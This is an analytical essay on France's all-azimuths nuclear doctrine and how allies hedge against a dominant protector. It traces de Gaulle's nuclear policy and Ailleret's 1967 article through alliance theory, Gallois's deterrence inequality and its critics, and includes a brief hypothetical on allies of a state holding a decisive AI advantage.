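# France's all-azimuths nuclear doctrine and hedging against a dominant ally

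## Why an ally might guard against its protector

The all-azimuths doctrine (from the French *tous azimuts*, "in all compass directions") was a French nuclear strategy of the late 1960s. General Charles Ailleret, chief of staff of the French armed forces, set it out in a defence journal in December 1967. *Un ultimo aspecto de la estrategia francesa*, a Spanish review of the article, ranked him third in France on defence questions, behind President Charles de Gaulle and the armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer. Ailleret argued that France should name no single enemy as the target of its deterrent and that its forces should be able to strike in every direction, which would include west, toward the United States.

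Yet France still belonged to the Atlantic alliance, the defence pact that the United States, Canada and ten European states had signed in 1949, although it had pulled its forces out of the integrated command in 1966. The Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann (1964) observed in *De Gaulle, Europe, and the Atlantic Alliance* that de Gaulle had never stopped calling the alliance indispensable, since the main threat was Soviet and only the Americans could check it. So France relied on the United States for its safety while its most senior soldier proposed a force that could, in principle, hit American cities. Messmer hinted at the reasoning when he listed the principles of French defence for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. He put the integrity of the territory and national independence first, and respect for international commitments second.

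### What a weaker ally fears

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing potential attackers that they would lose more than they could gain. In the 1950s the Atlantic allies deterred a Soviet invasion of West Germany largely by threatening to respond with American nuclear weapons. Such a threat is weak if the enemy can destroy the weapons before anyone fires them. Strategists therefore ask whether a state has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden in the ocean provides this capability, but bombers parked on a few known airfields may be destroyed before they can take off.

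A state that cannot deter its enemies alone can rely on a stronger ally, its protector. The most familiar risk is abandonment, since the protector may not come to its aid. David Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, cites France's failure to help its ally Russia in the war against Japan of 1904–05. The example is loose, because the Franco-Russian treaty covered war with Germany and its partners, and France broke no promise by staying out. But treaties usually leave some such gap. Article 5 of the Atlantic treaty obliges each member to assist an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which lets each member decide whether to use force.

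The worry grew once Soviet missiles could reach America, because a president who used nuclear weapons to save Western Europe would then be risking American cities. De Gaulle wondered whether any president would do it, according to *Franco-American relations*, a note from CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European history. Rubin finds the same anxiety among America's European allies since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025.

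The opposite danger is entrapment, in which the protector drags its ally into a war where the ally has little or no interest at stake. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) gives the example of Japan in the late 1950s. American bases in Japan could have drawn the country into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China, and the security treaty then in force gave Tokyo no way to influence American actions.

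Both of these fears concern a war with an outside enemy. An ally may also fear domination by its protector, which could use the ally's dependence to coerce it even without such an enemy. The United States did this in late 1956, when it withheld financial support from Britain until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Egypt.

An ally with such fears may hedge by keeping the alliance while paying for the means to do without its protector or resist it. Britain hedged after 1945 by building its own atomic bomb while still relying on American power in Europe. Hedging costs money, and the protector may take it as an insult or a threat.

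### Snyder's dilemma

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, is the standard account of abandonment and entrapment. Snyder credited the two terms to Michael Mandelbaum's *The Nuclear Revolution* (1981). He showed that they form a dilemma, because reducing one risk tends to raise the other. If a state backs its ally firmly, the ally may grow bolder towards the enemy and entrap its backer in a war. If the state holds back, the ally may doubt the alliance and abandon its partner. Each state must also decide whether to be firm or conciliatory towards the enemy, and the two choices interfere with each other. Snyder's example is Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before 1914. Grey understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were frightening Germany, but he could do little to reassure the Germans for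 fear that France and Russia would desert him.

Snyder thought this dilemma was much milder in the Cold War than in 1914, when there were several great powers and an unhappy ally could change sides. After 1945 there were only two, so the western Europeans had no realistic alternative to the United States, and the United States could not easily let them fall. Snyder distinguished direct dependence, the need for an ally's help in defending oneself, from indirect dependence, the interest in keeping an ally out of the enemy's hands. The Europeans depended heavily on the United States for their defence, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, through its strategic interest in containing Soviet power.

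Snyder considered the weakness of the alliance security dilemma one of the main reasons quarrels within the alliance persisted. This partly explains French behaviour. If Washington would defend Western Europe for its own reasons, France could defy Washington without losing much protection. The argument holds only as long as the protector has a rival to contain and considers the ally's territory worth defending against that rival.

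In the view of Peh and colleagues, a junior ally strongly fears both abandonment and entrapment because it lacks the means to prevent or escape either. The stronger partner may seem preoccupied with entrapment, but mostly because it has so little reason to worry about abandonment.

Snyder's remarks on bargaining also show how a protector can turn protection into control. A state deters an enemy by threatening to use force and restrains an ally by threatening to withhold it. A firm, explicit promise to the ally deters the enemy best, but a weak, ambiguous one gives the protector more leverage over the ally. A protector that wants obedience therefore has a motive to keep its promise vague, even though this somewhat weakens deterrence. Whether the result counts as restraint or domination depends largely on what the protector wants and on who is describing it. A weaker ally has to plan for both,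 since the protector can use the same threat to withhold force for either purpose.

### Layne's leash

Christopher Layne, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, examined American hegemony from the ally's side in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006). He defined hegemony as a preponderance of military and economic power that one state deliberately uses to order the international system. Layne argued that scholars who expected American hegemony to last were looking for the wrong sign of opposition when they pointed out that hardly any states were arming against the United States.

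In traditional balancing, a state that fears conquest builds up its forces or finds allies to deter or defeat the stronger power. Layne used the term leash-slipping, suggested by his colleague Michael Desch, for a different behaviour. A leash-slipping state does not expect the hegemon to attack it, but builds up its military so that it can conduct its own foreign policy and make the hegemon take its interests into account. Layne also called this insurance in case a hegemon that is harmless today later becomes predatory.

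Snyder's allies worry about how much help to give and expect against a common opponent, whereas Layne's worry about the protector's power itself, even when relations are good. Layne did not think American democracy removed this worry, because in his reading of history democracies treat one another no better than they treat other states once important interests are at stake. Many scholars of the "democratic peace" would dispute that, but a leash-slipping ally only has to think that the protector's goodwill might not last.

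Layne offered three cases: Britain between 1945 and 1948, France under de Gaulle, and the European Union's defence policy from 1999. The British case is instructive because Britain is usually seen as a loyal ally. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin hoped Britain could lead Western Europe and the Commonwealth as a "third force" equal to the United States and the Soviet Union. Clement Attlee, the prime minister who decided to build the British bomb, later explained the decision by saying of the Americans, "We couldn't allow ourselves to be wholly in their hands." The third force came to nothing, in Layne's judgement mainly because Britain no longer had the strength for it.

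The concept's weak point is that it depends on motive. The same bomb can serve to deter Moscow, impress Washington and make up for imperial decline, and historians have to judge which purpose mattered. Layne acknowledged that Bevin's biographer, Alan Bullock, thought Bevin was trying to draw the Americans into a lasting commitment to Europe, which is almost the opposite of slipping a leash. Layne's case for France is stronger because de Gaulle spoke openly of American hegemony and the need to escape it.

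A protector may also see harm in a hedge that no one has aimed at it. When the European Union decided in 2000 to form a rapid reaction force of 60,000 soldiers, no European government had suggested fighting the United States, but the American defence secretary, William Cohen, still warned that an independent European capability would make NATO a "relic of the past".

The all-azimuths doctrine went further than leash-slipping, which requires only that an ally be able to act without its protector. A force able to reach the protector's territory would also give the ally some means of resisting the protector. This is the second part of hedging, and it is much harder than the first to reconcile with an alliance.

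### France from 1940 to 1957

Germany defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940, despite France's alliance with Britain and one of the largest armies in Europe. Most of the British army in France escaped by sea from Dunkirk. The French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, appealed to President Franklin Roosevelt, who promised supplies but could not promise soldiers.

De Gaulle left for London and led the Free French from there, often in conflict with the powers that sheltered him. The United States kept up relations with the collaborationist Vichy government until November 1942, and did not recognise de Gaulle's provisional government until October 1944, two months after the liberation of Paris. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin did not invite him to Yalta in February 1945, where they discussed the future of Germany and Poland, and France had no seat at the Potsdam conference that summer.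 France did receive an occupation zone in Germany and a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. But Hoffmann thought de Gaulle was still guided twenty years later by the memory of this exclusion, when others had settled Europe's fate without the Europeans and, in the east, against them.

Nuclear weapons followed a similar course. During the war, French scientists had worked in the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, which was peripheral to the American bomb project. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which forbade sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. The law hurt Britain more than France, because Britain had been a full partner in the project, but it left both countries to build a bomb on their own if they wanted one. De Gaulle had already founded a French atomic energy commission in October 1945.

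Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and that autumn Britain and France attacked Egypt under a secret arrangement with Israel. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at rocket attacks in notes to London and Paris. The United States opposed the operation and, with the pound under heavy pressure, blocked the help that Britain needed from the International Monetary Fund. Britain stopped on 6 November, and the French, who had wanted to go on, could not do so alone.

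In Snyder's terms, Washington was restraining two allies to avoid entrapment in their colonial war, and it had never promised to support an attack on Egypt. To the French government, the same events looked like abandonment in the face of a Soviet nuclear threat and coercion by a friend. After the defeat, British governments set about repairing relations with Washington, while Guy Mollet's French government sped up its work towards a bomb. By 1957 France was preparing a test site in the Sahara. De Gaulle was still out of office, and Hoffmann noted that the leaders of the Fourth Republic, the regime before his return, had shared his wish for a less unequal alliance but had suppressed it.

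Hoffmann also explained why such a government might start guarding against its protector early. He wrote that the habit of dependence grows gradually, and that reliance on a friendly power is rarely annoying enough to provoke firm resistance. A nation may therefore not discover that it cannot free itself until it needs to.

### A decisive AI advantage

The same reasoning would apply more strongly to an ally of a state with a decisive AI advantage, meaning a lead in artificial intelligence large enough for that state to impose its will on others. If the United States held such a lead, its allies might run their armies, industries and research on American systems that Washington could withdraw, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to two AI models. The weapons they had kept for resisting pressure might also no longer work, for instance because the United States had learned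 to find submarines at sea. By then it could be too late to start building a hedge. This scenario is hypothetical. Rivals may stay close enough to the leader to prevent such an advantage, and a modest nuclear force may still deter a state however good its AI becomes.

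## 1958 to 1966: de Gaulle comes to treat the protector as a risk

De Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, when the war in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic. He took over a nuclear programme less than two years from its first test and an army that had assigned units to NATO's integrated command, where a common staff planned in peacetime for war and the supreme commander in Europe was always an American. In September de Gaulle asked the supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, whether there were American nuclear weapons in France and what part they played in NATO's targeting plans, but Norstad refused to answer.

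### The 1958 memorandum

On 17 September 1958 de Gaulle sent a proposal to President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Two crises had prompted it: American marines had landed in Lebanon in July, and in August China had begun shelling islands held by the American-backed government on Taiwan. De Gaulle complained in the *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (1958) that the allies shared the risks of such crises without sharing the decisions. In Snyder's terms, he feared entrapment, because a war over Taiwan could have brought Soviet bombs down on American bases in France even if no French minister had agreed to the war.

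De Gaulle's remedy was a new organisation with worldwide scope, which historians usually call a three-power directorate. The United States, Britain and France would jointly decide political questions affecting world security. They would also draw up strategic plans, including plans for using nuclear weapons, and carry them out if necessary. De Gaulle conceded that leaving such matters to Washington had seemed reasonable while the Americans were likely to keep their atomic monopoly, but that time had passed. He made any further development of France's part in NATO conditional on the new body, and threatened to invoke the treaty's revision clause.

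Washington understood the grievance. In January 1959 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told Eisenhower that de Gaulle resented France being in effect under American control through NATO while American military power remained entirely independent, according to Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1959). Later that year the acting secretary, Douglas Dillon, summarised the French demands as three in his *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower*: nuclear cooperation with a say in the use of the weapons, a common policy for regions such as Africa, and organised three-way consultation about the whole world. Dillon wrote that the United States was "unwilling or unable to meet fully these requests". It offered three-way talks instead, but these did not lead to a directorate.

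De Gaulle later claimed that he had always expected the memorandum to be refused. In *C'était de Gaulle*, his information minister, Alain Peyrefitte (1994), recorded him saying that it was only a means of diplomatic pressure. De Gaulle said he had been looking for a way out of NATO, so he "asked for the moon" and used the refusal to justify leaving step by step. He added that the British and Americans wanted to dominate France.

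This may be hindsight. *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower* shows that in 1960, after nearly two years of unsatisfactory answers, he was still proposing that the three leaders meet in September to work out a joint plan. If he had wanted only a refusal, he would have had no need to keep asking. In *Can We Do Business With De Gaulle?*, Thomas Hughes (1965), the State Department's intelligence director, could not tell whether de Gaulle had wanted real three-power planning or the status that came with it, and thought the only way to find out was to try it.

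### The speech of November 1959

On 3 November 1959 de Gaulle told an audience of officers that France's defence had to be French, that any war France fought had to be its own, and that the time for military integration had passed (*Discours de Charles de Gaulle devant l'Ecole militaire de Saint-Cyr*, 1959). The published text places the speech at Saint-Cyr, the army's academy, though some historians place it at the École militaire in Paris. De Gaulle's reasons were constitutional as well as military. French regimes had always drawn their legitimacy from defending the country, he argued, so a government that handed this task to others would lose its justification, and its generals would lose their authority.

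De Gaulle then announced a strike force, the *force de frappe*, built around atomic weapons. He said it had to be able to act anywhere on earth, because an enemy might destroy France from any point in the world. Many readers take this as the first statement of the all-azimuths idea, as Benoît Pelopidas and Sébastien Philippe (2020) note in *Unfit for purpose*, a reassessment of the early French nuclear force.

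The speech does contain the all-azimuths geography. But de Gaulle also told the officers that French strategy had to be combined with that of other countries, and that they would almost certainly fight beside allies. He added that France could either make its atomic weapons or buy them, as long as they belonged to France. In 1959 the obvious seller was the United States, and a leader planning to deter the Americans is unlikely to have hoped to do so with weapons bought from them. The speech fits better with a wish for freedom of action than with a plan to threaten Washington.

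### Gallois's inequality

Pierre Gallois, an air force officer who had served at NATO's European headquarters, supplied much of the theory and briefed de Gaulle on nuclear strategy in 1956. He later became head of sales at Dassault, which built France's Mirage IV nuclear bomber, so he had a commercial interest in the argument.

His theory of weak-to-strong deterrence holds that a small state can deter a large one by threatening damage greater than the small state is worth as a prize. According to Kirkus Reviews, which reviewed his book in English translation, Gallois defined deterrence as a product, the value of the weapons times the threatened nation's intention to use them. With the prize added, the threat deters an attack if

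p × D > V

Here p is the attacker's estimate of the probability of retaliation, D is the damage that retaliation would do to the attacker, and V is the value of the prize.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that conquering France is worth 10 to the Soviet Union and that French retaliation would cause it 100 in damage. Attacking is then not worthwhile if the probability of successful retaliation, p, is above 0.1. That probability is the chance that the French force survives and reaches its targets, multiplied by the chance that the president gives the order. If these are 0.5 and 0.4, p is 0.2 and the expected loss is 20, twice the value of conquering France. The same force could not protect a country worth 200 to the attacker, but France is a smaller prize, so a smaller threat is enough.

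Gallois relied heavily on uncertainty. He thought that even the slightest possibility of unacceptable damage would deter an enemy. The inequality supports his view if D is enormous, since a probability just above 1 per cent is enough when D is 1,000. When D is 100, the French need a probability just above 10 per cent. Gallois also accepted that the retaliatory force had to survive a first strike, so his argument still needed the first part of p.

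De Gaulle put the idea more crudely, as the ability to tear an arm off the aggressor. Pelopidas and Philippe show that his estimates of the necessary damage shifted between May 1962 and January 1963. At different times he wanted to be able to kill a quarter of the Russians, half of them, or as many as there were Frenchmen, a range of roughly 30 to 60 million people. The first French bombs and bombers could not have killed nearly that many. The shifting estimates suggest that he had never worked out what France was worth to Moscow, the quantity the theory depends on.

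### Perrin's and Aron's objections

Francis Perrin, the high commissioner of the French atomic energy commission, warned de Gaulle in a top-secret note in July 1959, before France's first nuclear test, that a small stock of atomic weapons risked creating a "dangerous illusion of force and independence". He argued that France could not start a nuclear exchange even when threatened with invasion. Using the weapons against Soviet cities would be national suicide, because a few tens of hydrogen bombs could wipe France out as a nation.

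Gallois's inequality leaves out French losses, but they affect the chance that the president would give the order. If the Soviet leaders put that chance at 0.1 instead of 0.4, p falls to 0.05 and the expected loss to 5, half the value of the prize. The threat then fails, even though the bombers are just as capable. The American political scientist Robert Lieber later made a similar argument about de Gaulle's successors. France threatened the Soviet Union with damage but faced annihilation itself, and Lieber doubted that anyone would believe a later president who claimed to prefer annihilation to surrender.

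Perrin also feared that French leaders might be tempted to use the force without weighing the consequences. This fear is in tension with his first warning, since a leader who might act rashly is a more credible deterrent than one who never would. Such rashness would also make the disaster worse if deterrence failed.

The third point in his note was that atomic weapons were no use in secondary wars, even for resisting outside pressure, and he cited Britain at Suez. Britain had tested its bomb four years earlier, but the bomb did nothing to protect the pound. Gallois's inequality concerns an attack on the country, and a protector's refusal to lend is not an attack. No one would believe a threat to answer such a refusal with nuclear weapons.

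Raymond Aron, the best-known French critic of the force, wrote in *Le Figaro* in November 1959 that the force as proposed could serve only as an element of prestige in diplomacy. By 1963 he was complaining that de Gaulle had never discussed atomic strategy in any meaningful detail. Pelopidas and Philippe place him, with the American columnist Joseph Alsop, among the analysts who thought France could not deter an attack before 1975. That objection mainly concerns the other part of p, the force's ability to survive and reach its targets. If that value drops from 0.5 to 0.1 while the president's resolve stays at 0.4, the expected loss is only 4.

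When Peyrefitte put such criticisms to him, de Gaulle answered that some of the bombers would get through. The better Gaullist reply was that a threatened nation's own weapons deter better than its protector's stronger ones, because a president in Washington would be risking New York for someone else's country. Suppose American weapons could do damage of 1,000, against 100 for the French. If the Soviet leaders put the chance of an American nuclear response at 0.005, their expected loss is 5, compared with 20 from the French force in the original example.

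The reply answers Perrin only in part, since a French president would be risking the whole of France. It barely answers Aron, because it assumes that the French force works. In 1963, a year before the bomber force entered service, Gallois himself told an American intelligence source that it was already obsolete.

### "Abusive protectors" and the "starter"

On 9 May 1962 de Gaulle said that the force was aimed at "abusive protectors" as well as at adversaries. The quotation comes from notes that Peyrefitte published more than thirty years later, but a presidential record of 26 May 1962 supports it. When the American ambassador, James Gavin, offered American protection, de Gaulle replied that he doubted how far it extended and also feared that the United States might become a colonising presence in Europe. Pelopidas and Philippe see this as a change, since de Gaulle had sought American help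 with his nuclear programme between 1958 and 1962.

Between those two conversations Hervé Alphand, the French ambassador in Washington, told his foreign minister in a confidential letter that the force had a different purpose. It was mostly meant to trigger the use of the American force without consulting the Americans. Strategists call this a catalytic posture, in which a small nuclear force is meant to bring in a stronger ally. De Gaulle reasoned the same way in private. In January 1963 he compared France to a man walking through a gunpowder store with a lighter. Later that year he told Peyrefitte that the alliance did not oblige the Americans to be at France's side at once, so the French force was needed as "the starter".

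If France fired nuclear weapons at Soviet cities, Soviet leaders would have to consider whether the United States was about to join the attack, and American leaders would have to consider whether the Soviets would strike them before finding out. A limited war in Europe could therefore quickly become a general one. Soviet leaders who foresaw this would be less inclined to attack France.

The catalytic idea answers Aron's objection to the inequality. Suppose French weapons alone threaten an expected loss of only 4. If attacking France also carries a 10 per cent chance of setting off an American strike causing damage of 1,000, the expected loss rises to 104. But almost all of that loss comes from American weapons, so the deterrent is no longer independent. Perrin's objection also remains, because someone in Paris still has to fire first.

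Washington saw this as entrapment by a weaker ally. McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, had written on 7 May 1962 that the French force "could only be a danger to all – including the French themselves".

Pelopidas and Philippe conclude that the early force fits a catalytic posture better than the independent deterrence that de Gaulle claimed in public. They have strong evidence of what officials said in private, but de Gaulle did not clearly choose between the two in his own papers. In a note of 3 May 1963, he wrote that France would strike Russia as soon as it was itself attacked, and that showing this resolve might have some deterrent effect. He then added that the strike might also bring in the Americans, whose weapons he called the only really effective defence of continental Europe.

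De Gaulle seems to have believed both that the Americans were reluctant to fight for France and that they were too ready to control the country. The first belief called for a nuclear force that would draw them into a war, and the second for one that would hold them off. Those purposes are hard to combine, but he did not have to choose between them while the force was still on order.

### The refusal of the Multilateral Force

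American strategy had meanwhile given de Gaulle new reasons for doubt. Garret Martin (2014), in *Untying the Gaullian Knot*, describes Washington's turn to "flexible response", a plan to meet a Soviet invasion with a range of forces before resorting to all-out nuclear war. Many Europeans took it as a sign that the Americans were detaching themselves from Europe's defence. The new thinking included the theory of a "pause" in the fighting before nuclear weapons came into use. Charles Bohlen, Gavin's successor in Paris, wrote in his *Memorandum From the Ambassador to France (Bohlen) to Secretary of State Rusk*, from December 1963, that this theory had helped de Gaulle more than anything else to argue that Europe could not rely on the Americans.

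Kennedy offered the allies a share in a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet with crews of mixed nationality and nuclear missiles that no one could fire without American consent. At a press conference on 14 January 1963, de Gaulle refused to put France's nuclear force into it and also vetoed Britain's entry into the European Economic Community.

The refusal suited every purpose he had given for the bomb. A force under an American veto could not retaliate for France if Washington hesitated, act as a starter, or free France from American control. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of which purpose mattered most to him.

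Bohlen concluded that no American concession on nuclear matters would change French policy. He thought de Gaulle believed that too close a tie with the United States could only erode a weaker country's sovereignty. But Bohlen thought de Gaulle wanted American forces to stay in Europe for the foreseeable future, and he saw no concerted move against the roughly 35,000 American troops and 180 installations in France.

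### Leaving the integrated command

A year later de Gaulle was planning the troops' departure. In December 1964, according to the second volume of Peyrefitte's *C'était de Gaulle* (1997), he said that the alliance with the United States was still indispensable but that integration and American command were finished. He described relations with the Americans as a struggle beneath the courtesies. The troops would have to start moving by 1967 to be gone in 1969, when members could first leave the treaty. If the Multilateral Force came into being, France would leave NATO's organisation at once.

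Hughes told his superiors in February 1965 that the Multilateral Force was speeding up a policy that already existed. De Gaulle had been gradually withdrawing French forces from NATO's integrated command since 1959. Hughes thought a bargain might hold him back, perhaps with three-power meetings presented as preparation for sessions of the United Nations Security Council, but he put the chances at well below even. Washington let the Multilateral Force lapse and de Gaulle left the command anyway, which supported Hughes's view that the policy did not depend on the force.

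De Gaulle told President Lyndon Johnson on 7 March 1966 that France would leave NATO's integrated commands. The letters and memoranda in *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO* (1966) set out the terms. France would stay in the alliance and fight beside any ally that suffered unprovoked aggression. The commands' headquarters would have to leave France, and American bases and depots would have to leave too unless they came under French authority. French troops would remain in Germany under a separate agreement, and France offered to discuss how they would fight alongside NATO in a war.

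The French government gave its allies several reasons. The Soviet threat was less immediate than in 1949, Europe had recovered economically, and a balance between the superpowers had replaced the American nuclear monopoly. It also argued that atomic weapons by their nature could not be integrated, and that the centre of international crises had moved to Asia, where not all the allies were involved. By then the United States was fighting in Vietnam, and the old complaint about sharing risks without sharing decisions now applied to that war.

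The other fourteen members answered that the integrated organisation was essential and that bilateral arrangements could not replace it. Johnson wrote that he was puzzled by the claim that allied troops impaired French sovereignty, since they had come at France's invitation. He had always seen their presence as "a wise and far-seeing exercise of French sovereignty". De Gaulle thought an invitation from a weak government in 1949 or 1950 should not bind a stronger one for good. Some of the sharpest criticism came from home. As defence minister in 1954, René Pleven had urged France to start thinking about nuclear weapons, but he evidently still wanted the American command. In his *Address given by René Pleven to the French National Assembly* (1966), he warned of the dangers to European security.

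### Abandonment or domination

The fear of abandonment explains the bomb better than it explains the withdrawal. De Gaulle's doubts about American resolve, his talk of a starter and his choice of Russia as the target in May 1963 all concern a protector that might not come. If that had been his only fear, he would have wanted to keep American soldiers in France, because their deaths in a Soviet attack would make it harder for Washington to stay out. Instead he sent them away. He could take that risk because a large American army would remain in West Germany, between France and the Soviet forces. The withdrawal did nothing to make American help more certain, but it gave him control over French territory and forces.

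Fear of domination better explains de Gaulle's shift, though he also had some fear of entrapment in Asia. Dulles had noticed the same resentment by January 1959, so the evidence does not rest only on Peyrefitte's recollections. The two fears were also connected. De Gaulle argued that a country without nuclear weapons must defer to another for its security and therefore for its policies. On this view, the bomb protects an ally from domination, even if it cannot hit the protector, by making the protector's threat to withhold help less frightening. Perrin's example of Suez shows the limit of this argument, because Washington had other ways to apply pressure.

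France's weapons are weaker evidence of its motives than the documents are. France ordered the first Mirage IV prototype in April 1957, before de Gaulle's return to power, and the air force originally planned the bomber for a joint attack on the Soviet Union with the Americans and the British. Pelopidas and Philippe argue that France chose its weapons first and found strategic reasons for them afterwards. At least until 1966, de Gaulle's quarrel with Washington was about who would command French forces and decide when they fought, which did not require France to aim a weapon at the United States.

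## 1967 to 1969: the all-azimuths doctrine and its retreat

By the end of 1966 de Gaulle had taken French forces out of NATO's command, but his government had not explained in detail what a nuclear force outside NATO's plans was for. Ailleret tried to do so in the December 1967 *Revue de Défense nationale*. His title, *Défense « dirigée » ou défense « tous azimuts »*, contrasted a defence directed at one chosen enemy with a defence in all directions.

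Ailleret, who had overseen the first French nuclear test in 1960 and became chief of staff in 1962, was an odd person to propose that France stand alone. At a 2024 conference, the historian Georges-Henri Soutou recalled that Ailleret got on very well with his West German counterparts at a time when Paris hoped to develop a common strategy with Bonn (proceedings published by the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, as *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle*, 2025). France was ready to share strategic ideas with the Germans, but never the weapons. Soutou blames the plan's failure on a sharp American reaction in 1963 and 1964.

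Ailleret kept working with NATO even after France left the integrated command. In August 1967, less than four months before his article appeared, he and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the supreme commander in Europe, agreed on how French troops in Germany might fight beside the allies in a war.

### Ailleret's argument

Ailleret began by arguing that states usually prepare for war against one preferred enemy and shape their defences around it. For France, that enemy had been Germany from 1871 and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Preparing for one enemy is cheaper than preparing for several, but it leaves a country badly placed if the danger comes from elsewhere.

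An attack can come even from a friend. In July 1940, after France had signed an armistice with Germany, the British navy attacked the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, killing nearly 1,300 French sailors. Britain had no wish to conquer France, only to keep the ships out of German hands. Ailleret had a similar danger in mind for the nuclear age, in which a state fighting someone else might want to use or destroy France for its own war aims.

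NATO was a directed defence because its members had organised it against the Soviet Union. Ailleret thought integration made France dependent on the United States and could drag it into a war that was not its own. De Gaulle had long made the same complaint, that France shared the risks without sharing the decisions.

Ailleret then argued that a modern force takes about twenty years to build, so the one France was planning in 1967 would serve in the late 1980s, and no one could foresee who would be dangerous then. Recent history supported his argument. France and Britain had signed the Treaty of Dunkirk, a defensive alliance against Germany, in March 1947, and by 1967 West Germany was an ally of both.

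He also asked whether one superpower might technically outclass the other and come to dominate it. Either outcome would have been bad for a France that depended on American protection. If the United States had come out ahead, it would have lost the reason Snyder gave for protecting France and tolerating its defiance. If the Soviet Union had, American protection would have been worth much less.

Ailleret's remedy was a substantial stock of ballistic missiles with worldwide range, so that France could deter an attacker anywhere. Their warheads would be in the megaton class, each with the explosive power of a million tons of TNT or more. France had no such missiles at the time. Its bombs averaged about 50 kilotons, a twentieth of a megaton, according to *Unfit for purpose*, and it did not test a hydrogen bomb until August 1968.

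The article ended with a choice between integration and autonomy, and Ailleret chose autonomy. He accepted that France might join an alliance once war came, if its own deterrent had failed to keep it out of the war, so he was not proposing neutrality. He never named the United States as a target, though missiles with worldwide range could clearly reach it.

Ailleret made the choice look starker than it was. In 1962 Britain had agreed to assign its nuclear force to NATO while keeping the right to use it alone when supreme national interests were at stake. Britain was buying its missiles from the United States, so Ailleret could have objected that its autonomy depended on continued American supply. But a country that built its own missiles could have avoided that dependence and still planned their use with its allies.

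### Does uncertainty justify aiming everywhere?

Ailleret was right that France could not know its enemies twenty years ahead, but that did not make every state equally likely to become one. In 1967 the Soviet Union had a large army in East Germany, while the United States had just withdrawn its soldiers from France at de Gaulle's request. The Soviet Union was still the main danger in 1987.

Insuring against unlikely threats can still make sense, depending on how much it weakens the defence against the likeliest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that France could afford either 50 missiles able to reach only the Soviet Union or 30 able to reach any country, and that one in five would survive a surprise attack. France would then have 10 missiles left for retaliation with the short-range force, or 6 with the worldwide force. If 5 were enough to deter Moscow, France could choose the worldwide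 force without weakening its main defence. If deterring Moscow took at least 8, the worldwide force would leave France exposed to its likeliest enemy.

The case for all azimuths depends partly on how much damage is needed to deter an attack, a question strategists had already debated. Someone who agrees with Gallois that a slight risk is enough can justify spreading the force widely. Aron doubted the force's value even against Moscow, so he would have considered worldwide range excessive.

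Ailleret's point about time is stronger than his point about ignorance. Long-range weapons take many years to develop, so a government has reason to start early. Choosing targets is usually much quicker and can wait until an enemy appears. Uncertainty about the 1980s therefore justified buying flexible missiles, but not preparing strikes on American cities in 1967. France did not fully have this flexibility, because the design of the land-based missiles it was about to install largely fixed their aim.

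France might also have waited for signs of danger, since a hostile American government would probably not have appeared overnight. But if relations could collapse in five years and a missile took twenty to develop, the warning would have come fifteen years too late. As a compromise, France could have paid for the slow part, the research on engines, guidance and warheads, and put off building the missiles. This would have cost much less than building them and shortened the delay if France ever needed them.

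Any such programme could also increase the danger it was meant to guard against. If American officials concluded that France was preparing to threaten their cities, they would have less reason to share technology or intelligence with it, and more reason to plan against its force. Ailleret's refusal to name an enemy reduced this risk a little, because it let Washington treat the doctrine as a general principle and spared both governments a quarrel over a declared threat. It also suited de Gaulle's diplomacy with Moscow, because it meant the force was not officially anti-Soviet.

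It is hard to say when the missiles would have been useful against a protector. They might have made an American president hesitate to seize French ports during a war with another country. But a French president who fired at an American city would have invited the destruction of France, so Perrin's warning about national suicide applies here as much as to a Soviet attack. The missiles would have been even less useful against financial pressure like that of 1956. Ailleret was guarding against an attempt to take French territory, although the United States' record suggested that it would put pressure on the currency instead.

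Ailleret's question about one superpower outclassing the other is the part of the article closest to the hypothesis of a decisive AI advantage, and it raises a further difficulty. A state whose technology could neutralise the other superpower's thousands of nuclear weapons could probably neutralise a few dozen French ones too. An independent force helps France while the superpowers remain roughly balanced, and it may help if the leader's advantage does not cover French weapons. Otherwise, it could fail in the case that worried him.

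### De Gaulle's endorsement and the secret instruction

A chief of staff could hardly have published such an article against the president's wishes, and de Gaulle soon adopted its argument. On 27 January 1968 he told officers at the Centre des hautes études militaires, the college in Paris for future senior commanders, that France was building nuclear weapons for generations to come. He said these weapons had to be all-azimuths because no one could know who would govern the United States, the Soviet Union or Germany in twenty years. He told the officers to get used to the idea in their studies and their thinking.

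De Gaulle had already called in 1959 for a force able to act anywhere on earth. In that speech, which CVCE reproduces, he also explained integration as the product of a time when the free world could believe it faced an imminent and unlimited threat. By 1968 he was more interested in threats that did not exist yet. Listing the United States alongside the Soviet Union was provocative, but he was talking about what the United States might become, and he did not accuse the Johnson administration of planning to attack anyone in Europe.

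De Gaulle had also issued a secret presidential instruction in 1967. Soutou published a study of it, together with its 1974 successor, in the *Revue historique des armées* in 2004. Secret instructions are useful evidence of what a government believes because they are not written to impress foreigners. That matters here because many people have dismissed the all-azimuths doctrine as Gaullist rhetoric.

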